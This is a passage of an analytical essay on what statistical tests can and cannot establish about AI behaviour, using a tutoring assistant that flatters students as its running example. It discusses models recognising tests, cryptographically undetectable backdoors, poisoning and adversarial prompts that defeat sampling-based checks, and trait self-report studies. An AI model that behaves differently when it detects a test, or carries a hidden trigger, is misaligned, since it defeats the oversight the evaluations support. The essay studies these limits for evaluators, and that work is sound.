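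The assistant can behave this way without changing between the test and deployment. The same *h* applies to both, with low values for numbered messages and high values for the rest. If the model received exactly the same input in both settings, including the system prompt and any tool output, its probability of flattering would be the same too. Making a test realistic means removing differences in that input.

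In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute separate two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those in the environment, such as unconvincing tool output, and those in the task. If deployment contained the same tasks in the same proportions, a task that made a model suspicious in testing would make it equally suspicious in deployment, and the test would still be representative. We can't assume this for a test of whether a model will sabotage safety research, because companies may not yet give models such tasks.

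They built simulated coding sessions and asked models to tell them apart from records of real use at the institute. When the simulated sessions had ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time. When the simulated sessions offered opportunities for sabotage, the models identified them as tests more reliably.

Even an accuracy of 62 percent is compatible with a large difference in rare behavior. When a judge sees one item from each source and must tell them apart, its accuracy can't exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. If we ignore sampling error, 62 percent accuracy therefore implies a TV distance of at least 0.13. A distance of that size could add 13 percentage points to an upper limit on the rate of sabotage. The distance may partly reflect who wrote the responses, since the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5,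 while the simulated sessions shown to each judge contained that judge's own responses. That difference wouldn't help a model recognize a simulated session during the test.

A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it is being tested during safety evaluations with how often it says so in deployment traffic. A large difference would be a warning sign, but the report notes that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead looked inside the network, training simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models with public weights. For every model, the best classifier rated a random evaluation prompt as more likely to be a test than a random deployment prompt more than 70 percent of the time.

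That finding alone doesn't show that the models behave differently in tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that a model may represent the distinction internally without acting on it. It compares behavior on prompts that match in meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. If the company did this and found that removing item numbers changed the flattery rate by at most half a percentage point, it could add that amount to its limit. It would still have to assume that item numbers were the only clue that mattered.

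Rewriting the prompts can reduce the problem. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) raised the share of prompts that a classifier labeled as similar to deployment from 14.8 to 26.4 percent, while random changes had almost no effect. The classifier still labeled nearly three-quarters of the prompts as tests. The rest may also contain clues that another classifier, or the model under test, would detect.

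### The worst case for a passive test

A test can fail even when every deployed input has some chance of appearing in it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error of a *passive* evaluator, who draws *m* independent inputs from the evaluation distribution and sees only the model's responses.

Consider two assistants that respond identically to every message outside some set of triggers. Only one of them behaves badly on the triggers, where its average loss differs from the safe assistant's by *L*. A test message is a trigger with probability at most *ε*, and a deployed message is one with probability at least *δ*. The assistants' average losses in deployment therefore differ by at least *δL*. The proof has four steps:

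1. With probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*m*, the test contains no triggers. Both assistants then produce the same responses, so the evaluator has no way to tell them apart.
2. Take the midpoint between the two true deployment losses. Any estimate is on the wrong side of it for one of the assistants, and is off by at least *δL*/2 for that one.
3. Suppose that a coin toss decides which assistant the evaluator receives. If the test contains no triggers, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time. The overall probability of this is at least (1 − *ε*)^*m*/2.
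4. Multiplying the two gives an expected error of at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

This is an average over the two assistants, so the error is at least this large for one of them.

Suppose the company collected its pool early in the year, when one message in 10,000 mentioned having an exam the next day. During exams, one message in five does. One assistant never flatters, and the other flatters exactly when a student mentions such an exam. With *ε* = 0.0001, *m* = 1,000, *δ* = 0.2 and *L* = 1, the bound is 0.05 × 0.9999^1000, or about 0.045. No method of analyzing the 1,000 responses can guarantee an expected error below 4.5 percentage points for both assistants.

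The unavoidable error is about twice what the proof shows. The proof counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint, but if the test contains no triggers, the distances from any estimate to the two true losses add up to at least *δL*. Their average is therefore at least *δL*/2, which doubles the bound to about 0.09. An evaluator who ignored the test and always answered 10 percent would be off by exactly 0.1 for either assistant, so the 1,000 messages can reduce the error very little here.

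This is consistent with the exact limit, because the second assistant's rate in the pool is 0.01 percent, below 0.30 percent. But the density ratio for messages about exams is 2,000, so the ratio limit is above 100 percent and therefore uninformative. The company would need about 30,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one message about exams.

The paper is a single-author preprint, but readers can check the short proof above without relying on the rest of it. The result concerns the worst case over possible models. It shows that a passive test can't rule out such an assistant, but it isn't evidence that any existing model behaves this way. The conditions don't require deception. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who drives only in snow.

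Srivastava also considers an *adaptive* evaluator, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier responses. In this construction, a random rule makes each input a trigger with probability *ε*, so no strategy for choosing inputs finds triggers more easily than any other. The worst expected error is at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*). With the same numbers, this bound is only about 0.00002, because triggers are on average as rare in deployment as in the test.

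In a cryptographic version, triggers can be common in deployment but practically impossible to find. It assumes there are trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever controls the deployment has the key and uses it to make every input a trigger. An evaluator with realistic computing power and no key has only negligible success in telling the safe model from the unsafe one. The evaluator must also be unable to compute the function, because otherwise they could construct triggers directly.

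Srivastava's last main result concerns an evaluator who can inspect the model's internal activity and has samples from deployment. It gives a number of samples that should be enough to estimate the deployed loss, depending on how accurately a probe detects the triggers. The proof is unreliable because it treats averages over only the flagged or unflagged inputs as if they covered the whole sample. An extension to triggers that only partly change the response also contains an error, because it uses the assumed minimum size of the change as a maximum.

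## Proofs about inputs an adversary chooses

In the exam example, the assistant's failures became common because students' circumstances changed. An attacker who wants a screenshot of the tutoring assistant praising a wrong answer doesn't have to wait for such a change, and can look for a message that produces that praise and then send only that message. The reviewer's test estimates the average over the pool of *h*(*x*), the probability of flattery in reply to message *x*, but the attacker is interested in the largest value of *h*(*x*).

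### A true bound and a certain failure

Suppose the pool holds ten million messages, all equally likely at each draw. One assistant never flatters. A second assistant gives the same replies except on any ten chosen messages, where it always flatters. The chance of drawing one of those ten messages is one in a million per draw.

The second assistant's flattery rate across the pool is 0.0001 percent, which is within the 0.30 percent limit. A sample of 1,000 draws misses all ten messages about 999 times in 1,000, as with the one-in-a-million message in the first section, and the reviewer then sees the same results from both assistants. An attacker who knows one of the ten messages succeeds every time. The argument depends only on the messages' probability, so it works for any ten. Even when the failure rate is at most 0.30 percent, no analysis of the sample alone can prove that no message fails.

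The rate does limit flattery on messages that are common enough. *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) is one term of the sum *r*(*P*), and no term is negative, so

*h*(*x*) ≤ *r*(*P*) / *P*(*x*).

In a pool where one question about Australia made up 1 percent of the messages, the assistant could flatter in at most 30 percent of its replies to that question. For any message with a probability below 0.30 percent, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. This is the same density ratio limit, applied to an attacker who always sends the same message.

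More clean draws lower the upper limit on the total probability of failing messages. With *n* clean draws, that limit is about 3/*n*, so the company would need about 3 million draws to bring it down to one in a million. The limit never reaches zero, and an attacker needs only one failing message. The company could instead run all ten million messages, which would show whether any message in the pool fails if the assistant always gave the same reply to the same message. But attackers can write messages that are not in the pool. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words. An assistant could flatter in reply to every sequence outside the pool and still have a rate of zero across the pool.

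Like Srivastava's pair of assistants, the construction shows only what is possible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect failing inputs in practice. Within its mathematical framework, prompts can trigger any behavior that a model has a nonzero probability of showing, and longer prompts can trigger it with higher probability.

### Coverage at every single input

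Conformal prediction has the same gap between an average and a single input. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who predicts an interval for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The intervals could be right for 95 percent of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Patients would prefer *conditional coverage*, which requires the interval to contain the outcome with probability at least 1 − *α* at almost every input *x*, whatever the distribution.

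*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no useful method can guarantee this for continuous inputs, where no exact value has a positive probability. In Vovk's version, if the outcome can be any number, a method with this guarantee must report an infinitely long prediction set with probability at least 1 − *α* at almost every such input. If the outcome is one of a finite number of labels, the set must include each label with probability at least 1 − *α*. For teachers' ratings in whole numbers from 0 to 100 and a target of 90 percent, the set would contain about 91 of the 101 ratings on average.

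The proof resembles the construction with ten messages. Suppose a method often reports a short interval near some input. We can surround that input with a region so improbable that the calibration sample almost certainly misses it, then change the outcomes there to values outside the interval. The sample looks the same as before, so the method reports the same interval, which is now wrong. The guarantee must also hold for the changed distribution, so the method can't provide it.

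Barber and colleagues then require only coverage of 1 − *α* in every group that makes up at least a share *δ* of the population. A crude way to get this is to make the intervals miss at most *αδ* of all outcomes, since they then miss at most *α* of the outcomes in any such group. To cover 90 percent of ratings in every group with at least 10 percent of the messages, the tutoring company would aim for 99 percent overall and use the 990th of its 999 scores instead of the 900th. For groups as small as 1 percent, it would use the largest score, and for groups as small as 0.1 percent, it would have to report the whole slider. Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, no method can do substantially better than this crude one.

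Better guarantees are possible for groups the company names in advance. Vovk calibrates separately within each category, and Lei and Wasserman do so within small regions of the input space. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other weaker definitions that partly avoid the impossibility. Barber and colleagues allow many overlapping groups, provided the groups' VC dimension is small compared with *δ* times the sample size. The company could therefore guarantee 90 percent coverage for Portuguese messages and for students who argue, but an attacker could still choose the worst message in either group.

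Messages, however, are discrete, and every message in the pool has a positive probability. Vovk notes that the impossibility doesn't apply to such inputs, because a method can rely on just the examples with exactly the same input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that, with a finite number of possible inputs, intervals for the average outcome at each one become narrow as the sample grows. For yes-or-no verdicts, that average is *h*(*x*). The difficulty is getting enough repeats. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that the intervals can shrink toward zero width only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size. For 1,000 verdicts, that square is one million, so as a rough guide, a pool of ten million equally likely messages is too varied.

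Unlike a doctor, the company can repeat one message as often as it likes and compute a limit for that message alone. If it wants a limit of 0.30 percent for each of the ten million messages, with 95 percent confidence that every limit is correct, it needs about 6,400 clean replies to each under the Bonferroni correction. That is 64 billion replies in total, and the limits would still cover only messages in the pool.

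### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A tester can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a clever search can fail if whoever trained the model is dishonest. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism with a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

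The main theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, which is weaker than the one behind Srivastava's cryptographic result because the functions don't need a trapdoor. If the assumption holds, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor under any training procedure. An attacker who has the backdoor's key can slightly alter any input to get any chosen output. An efficient algorithm that can query both the original and backdoored models, but lacks the key, has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which they differ. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key create new ones.

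The bank's random tests would still give a correct error rate, because a randomly drawn ordinary application has a vanishingly small probability of being an altered one. In this respect, the backdoored classifier is like the assistant that flatters on ten messages. The theorem also shows that choosing the test inputs cleverly doesn't help.

An inspector who can't find a differing input might still notice the backdoor by reading the model's weights and seeing the extra machinery. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result about inspectors with full access to the weights and training data, but they prove it only for certain networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and under stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are. In these cases, the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers, so an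 audit of the training would have to check where those numbers came from. Neither result is evidence that any language model in use has a backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting backdoors can't provide this kind of secrecy. Suppose an attacker only adds labeled examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without. If training on them teaches the model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with similar examples can learn this too by running the same training. The result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, in which the trainer uses the weights or the random numbers. It also doesn't help the tutoring company's reviewer much, because the defender needs as many representative labeled examples as the attacker used, and 1,000 clean draws contain no triggers.

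### What a rate still limits

A critic might conclude that rate claims say nothing about attackers. That goes too far. Consider a student who knows no special message and keeps drawing from the pool until the assistant flatters. If the rate is *p*, the probability of at least one success in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

At the reviewer's limit of 0.30 percent, the chance of at least one success is 3 percent in ten tries, 26 percent in 100 and 95 percent in 1,000. The last figure equals the confidence level because the reviewer computed the limit from the same number of draws. So the company can conclude that a student with ten tries will probably fail, but it has little reassurance about one with 1,000. To hold the second student's chance of success to 1 percent, the company would need a rate of about 0.001 percent, and about 298,000 clean draws to establish it.

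A student who draws one message and sends it repeatedly does no better on average. If the assistant never flatters in reply to that message, every try fails.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more of the information in each test message. They estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that query *i* produces the harmful behavior, even if most of its responses are harmless. If each of *n* queries gets one response, the probability of at least one harmful response is

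1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

They then take the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate to much larger sets of queries, using a formula from the statistics of extreme values. In one experiment, they used 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 further requests. The forecasts for four older Claude models were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Such a forecast can warn a developer about failures that the test was too small to show, but it isn't an upper bound, because the formula may not fit the rarest queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution, and in these tests the attackers don't adapt to the model's responses.

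Lower limits are more informative about attackers than upper ones. If the reviewer finds three flattering replies in 1,000, the exact lower limit on the rate is 0.08 percent with 95 percent confidence. A single confirmed case would prove that the pool contains messages that can lead to flattery, but the lower limit also shows how easy they are to find. At the same confidence, someone who draws 1,000 times from the pool has at least a 56 percent chance of getting at least one flattering reply. A test can therefore establish that an assistant is vulnerable to attack, but not that it isn't.

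The company can also measure the success rate of a particular attack. Suppose it writes a program that draws a message from the pool, rewrites it up to 20 times in response to the assistant's replies, and stops if the assistant flatters. The program adapts during a run, but the company fixed its rules beforehand, so each run is an independent draw with a yes-or-no result. If none of 1,000 runs produces flattery, the program's success rate is at most 0.30 percent with 95 percent confidence. Certificates over a fixed distribution of "adversarial" prompts are claims of the same kind.

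The limit doesn't apply to a program that rewrites each message 50 times, or to a person with a different idea. The company can't extend it to every possible attack either, because one possible attack is a program that sends one of the ten messages. Attackers also respond to defenses. Kaneko notes that iterative jailbreak attacks can already produce new inputs to replace the ones a filter blocks.

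### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

One family of methods drops the assumption of a fixed distribution altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust prediction intervals after every case. Suppose that the tutoring company wants its intervals to miss a share *α* of the teachers' ratings. It starts with an error level *α*₁, and after reply *t* it updates the level by

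*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the teacher's rating and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the size of the steps. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it slightly, which makes the next interval narrower.

If the level falls below 0, the method reports the whole range of ratings, which can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the method reports an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. Adding up the updates over *T* replies shows that the share of misses differs from *α* by at most

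(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*γT*).

Gibbs and Candès used *γ* = 0.005 in their experiments. With *α* and *α*₁ both at 0.1, the difference is at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 replies and 1.8 points after 10,000. This bound holds wherever the messages come from, even if an attacker chooses each one after seeing the previous intervals.

The guarantee concerns only the average over time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that the usual guarantee about the next case is impossible for arbitrary sequences. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds that the right long-run average doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the example of a method that ignores the data and gets approximately 90 percent coverage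 by reporting the widest possible interval in 90 percent of cases and the narrowest in the other 10 percent. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline and calls its predictions "practically useless". An attacker could push the company's intervals in the same direction by repeatedly sending messages on which the automated grader is badly wrong.

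The method also needs feedback, so a teacher would have to rate every reply. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers a predictor that can either report a set or ask for the correct answer. The aim is to control both the coverage and how often it asks, against an adversary who fixes the whole sequence in advance. This would save the teachers' time, but the setting excludes attackers who adapt to earlier replies.

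Protection against arbitrary sequences can also make a method worse on ordinary data. With constant steps, the interval width keeps changing after every reply even if the messages are independent draws from one distribution. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) worked out when this is unavoidable in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They require the share of misses after *T* cases to be within a constant times *T*^(−*β*) of the target on every sequence. A method can meet this requirement and still have errors of the same order as split conformal prediction on independent draws only if *β* is at most 1/2. The constant steps of Gibbs and Candès correspond to *β* = 1. A company that mostly expects ordinary students could therefore use split conformal prediction and intervene only when the running total of misses comes close to the permitted limit.

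A similar update can control flattery itself. Suppose the company's filter becomes stricter whenever a flattering reply reaches a student and slightly less strict otherwise. At its strictest, the filter withholds every reply. By the same argument, the share of messages that end with flattery reaching a student can't stay above the target for long, whatever anyone sends. But the company has to find out about each flattering reply that gets through, and an attacker may force the filter to withhold almost everything. The target also permits some failures, and the attacker can choose which messages they occur on.

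### Claims about every input in a region

A tester who wants to bound the failure rate at every input in a region needs a premise about the untested inputs. One is *smoothness*, which limits how fast the model's behavior can change as the input changes. Suppose someone proves that replacing one word of a message changes the probability of flattery by at most 0.1 percentage points. The company sends one 20-word message 1,000 times and sees no flattery, so the rate for that message is at most 0.30 percent with 95 percent confidence. The rate is then at most 0.50 percent for every message that differs from it in one or two words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this bound covers about 19 billion messages.

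The conclusion depends almost entirely on the smoothness premise, which random sampling can't establish. The assistant that always flatters on ten messages may never flatter on messages that differ from them by one word. It would then violate the premise but almost certainly pass the reviewer's test.

If nobody can prove that a model is smooth, a company can make it smoother by averaging its outputs over randomly altered copies of the input, a method Goldwasser and colleagues analyze. Inputs within a chosen distance of each other then get nearly the same output, even if a dishonest trainer built the model. Their proof that the averaged model is also accurate assumes smoothness conditions on the correct answers and the input distribution. A larger distance gives more protection but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who can alter the input by much more than that distance can still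 use a backdoor.

Distance is also harder to define for text than for numbers. Adding "not" changes one word but can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The assistant should then respond differently, so a proof that its behavior hardly changed would show a fault.

*Formal verification* proves a statement for every input in a defined set by reasoning about the model's computation. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) applies it to small blocks that work with three language models and answer yes-or-no questions about people from chains of statements. Each of the 23 training runs that learned the task produced a block proven to answer correctly for any number of statements, under stated conditions such as the absence of cycles. The proof assistant Lean also checked nine of these proofs.

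The main lesson of one rejected block is that a random test must match how the block will be used. The block was right in all 3,000 random contexts when it ran until it came to rest. In use, however, the model reads the block's answer after a fixed number of steps, and at that point the answer was wrong for chains of four or more statements. A random test that stopped at the same step could have caught this error. The proofs take the block's inputs as given, and only measurement can show how reliably the language model reads the text and supplies them.

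*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) combines proof and testing in another way. For each input, it builds a simplified version of the model that never overstates the probability of a successful output, which gives a proven lower limit on that probability. The number of test inputs whose limit exceeds a threshold is then a lower limit on the number whose true probability exceeds it. To extend this result beyond the test set, the tester still has to draw the test set at random from a stated distribution.

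Some backdoored networks are indistinguishable from honestly trained ones to any efficient inspector, so no efficient procedure can reliably certify robust networks while rejecting these backdoored ones. Averaging over altered inputs avoids this problem because it changes the model's behavior without having to detect the backdoor.

### Whether a trait claim reaches further

A realist could say that a trait claim is stronger here. "The assistant is not sycophantic" applies to messages that nobody has sampled, including those an attacker might write. If the claim means that the assistant would never flatter, it rules out all ten failing messages, which the rate claim does not.

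But the claim's wider scope doesn't give the reviewer any more evidence for it. The strong trait claim is true only of the assistant that never flatters, while the rate claim is also true of the one that flatters on ten messages. 1,000 clean draws raise the odds that the reviewer has the first assistant rather than the second by a factor of only about 1.001, so someone who was unsure which it was before the test should be almost as unsure afterwards.

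Most people use trait words less strictly. An honest person may lie under threat, and an assistant may have a real tendency to correct students even if a carefully written prompt can overcome it. On the masking view of dispositions, the prompt hides the trait without removing it. This is a reasonable way to talk about traits, but an assistant with the trait may then still flatter when attacked, so the claim gives the tutoring company no protection against attacks. A realist who wants the claim to rule out successful attacks has to defend the strict version.

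The best realist reply is that the second assistant is artificial. Training shapes a network's responses to many messages at once, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that flatters on ten arbitrary messages and nowhere else. If the supplier is honest, this is a good reason to give such an assistant a low probability before the test. It doesn't rule out less arbitrary failures, such as flattery in reply to an unusual style of argument that the pool lacks. It also doesn't help with a supplier who plants a backdoor.

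A realist could identify what produces flattery in the network and prove that no message in some region can activate it. Like a proof of smoothness, this would support a claim about every message in the region. An instrumentalist could accept the same proof, because its conclusion concerns only which replies the assistant can give to which messages.

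## Experiments on whether trait scores predict behavior elsewhere

Realists expect a trait measured in one situation to predict behavior in others, including situations missing from the tutoring company's pool. Researchers can test this by measuring the supposed trait one way and the behavior another way, then checking whether the two correlate.

### Asking models about themselves

A questionnaire is the easiest test to run. *The Personality Illusion* compared questionnaire answers with behavior in 12 models trained to follow instructions, from a small Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered a questionnaire about self-regulation and the Big Five Inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

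The models then did tasks adapted from experiments on people. In a card game that measures risk-taking, they were told that good cards won points and bad cards lost them, and they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In a test of stereotyping, they matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". One measure of honesty compared a model's stated confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy, and another compared that confidence with the confidence it gave when it reviewed those answers. To test for sycophancy, the researchers gave the model a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

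The researchers repeated all of this 27 times per model, using three system prompts, three temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks its words) and three runs of each combination. For each model and task, they fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates how behavior changes with each trait score while letting the baseline differ between prompts and temperatures. They then checked whether each estimate had the sign that studies of people suggest. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, so a positive link between agreeableness and sycophancy counted as a match.

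About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the expected direction, and chance would give 50 percent. The share was higher for some of the larger models, at 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B had a confidence interval entirely above 50 percent. If every model matched only by chance and the results were independent, at least one of 12 such intervals would still lie entirely above 50 percent about a quarter of the time.

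The researchers also tried to change the traits by giving models a persona. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported. The effect on sycophancy was small and depended on how they worded the instruction.

### What the null results leave open

These results show that the tutoring company shouldn't use a Big Five questionnaire to forecast flattery, but they don't show that models lack traits. A questionnaire can fail to predict behavior because the trait doesn't exist or because the questions measure it badly, and the results look the same in both cases.

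Realists could raise two further objections to the design. First, a language model's traits may not have the same links to behavior as a person's, so an unexpected sign doesn't rule out a stable link. Second, the regressions compared each model with itself under different settings. The more stable a model's trait is, the less its score varies between those settings, and the harder an effect is to detect. Realists could reasonably expect clearer results from comparing different models.

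Two studies from June 2026 address parts of this. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), largely by the same team, replaced the questionnaire with questions about particular policies, such as avoiding losses in the card game, and used the Big Five for comparison. The team made this change because even in people, Big Five scores rarely correlate with a specific behavior above 0.20 (0 is no linear relationship and 1 is a perfect one), while stated intentions about a specific behavior correlate with it at about 0.47.

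The experiments covered 11 models, each under 54 combinations of settings. In some runs, the model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation, where it could still read its answers. In others, it did each in a new conversation. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behavior in one arrangement matched its behavior in the other.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior across the two arrangements |
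|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the figure for people. The Big Five predicted almost nothing on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.07 at best. A better questionnaire can therefore predict behavior much more accurately, as the realist suspected.

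But the link for sycophancy disappeared when the models could no longer see their answers. Their self-reports stayed fairly consistent between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior did not. The link probably arose because answering questions about a policy led the models to adopt it. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall in separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

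The honesty result is the strongest evidence here for real traits, because most of the link between score and behavior remained. Kocielnik and colleagues treat it as provisional because the task's design prevented one of their checks for general response style. The result also concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, which may have little to do with whether the model corrects a student.

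On stereotyping, when a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, it showed more bias, and this result was stable. The researchers had expected the reversal, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. An instrumentalist can use a negative correlation for prediction as easily as a positive one. A realist who takes the questionnaire as a measure of fairness has to explain why higher scores go with more bias.

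Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but no model gained a new reliable link between self-report and behavior. The link for honesty weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

### A questionnaire written for language models

The other study addresses the complaint that researchers borrowed the traits they measure from human psychology. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers to the direct questions formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were almost identical in two halves of the data, and each scale was internally consistent.

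Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models. A panel of three language models graded all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. This design compares models with one another, so stable traits would make the differences easier to detect.

Across the five factors, the average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were noisy, but they were good enough to reveal a much stronger link, since agreement between people and the grading models averaged 0.51. Agreement was highest for guardedness, at 0.63, yet the models' self-reported guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

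Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its interval included zero. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Models that called themselves verbose wrote hardly any more words than the others.

The form of the questions may be part of the problem. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire. A model's questionnaire answers may show little beyond how it fills in questionnaires.

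Self-reported responsiveness correlated with the grading models' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at 0.18. The difference was barely significant in a single uncorrected test, so it needs replication. If the difference holds up, a researcher who checked self-reports only against model graders could conclude that the questionnaire worked, even though human ratings gave it little support.

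The two studies suggest that self-report is a poor measure of most traits, but they are much weaker evidence against traits themselves. In Contreras's data, people and grading models both rated some models as more guarded than others, so a realist can give up questionnaires and measure traits through behavior.

### Training one trait and measuring the others

If a trait causes many kinds of behavior, strengthening it should change all of them. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and caring about the user. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before its training as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

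They had four ways to strengthen a trait:

- a system prompt that told the model to show it
- eight examples of it placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning, meaning further training, on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded responses that a grader scored highly for the trait

Not every method suited every model, so the researchers tested ten combinations of model and method in 240 runs. They excluded 24 runs that failed to strengthen the intended trait. After each run, a grading model scored the altered model's responses from 0 to 100 on every trait, using at least 100 test questions per trait.

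*Spillover* is the change in trait *B* after someone strengthens trait *A*:

*S*(*A* → *B*) = *z*(*B* after strengthening *A*) − *z*(*B* before).

To get *z*, the researchers convert each score *s* to

ln( (*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*) ),

average the results over the test questions for *B*, and divide by the standard deviation of the converted scores. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale. Before the division, a rise from 50 to 55 adds about 0.20 and a rise from 90 to 95 adds about 0.70. A spillover of 1 means that *B* rose by one standard deviation. The typical spillover was about a quarter as large as the effect on the trained trait.

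The researchers then tried to forecast the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured effects. A correlation of 1 would mean the forecast ranked the effects correctly by size.

| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts for the same traits on the same model | 0.58 |
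| Average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same traits on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on text chosen to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from *B* to *A* | 0.18 |

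### Evidence for shared structure

The 0.71 figure shows that spillover follows a pattern that carries over between models. Correlations between human traits also predict some of this pattern, with a figure of 0.32 that rises to about 0.41 for the pairs of traits most closely related in people.

Hunter and colleagues used factor analysis to find which of 19 traits rose and fell together across all the altered versions of a model, after subtracting each method's average effect. Three factors accounted for about half the variance. The first combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second had agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness at the other. The third combined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three factors appeared in each of the models, with a similarity of at least 0.92 on a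 scale where 1 is a perfect match. In shuffled data, the similarity rarely exceeded 0.58.

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that trait words describe more than isolated behaviors, but it doesn't show that every trait groups the same behaviors in models as in people. *The Personality Illusion* predicted that agreeable models would be more sycophantic, because agreeable people are. In the spillover data, sycophancy mostly appeared alongside narcissism and power-seeking.

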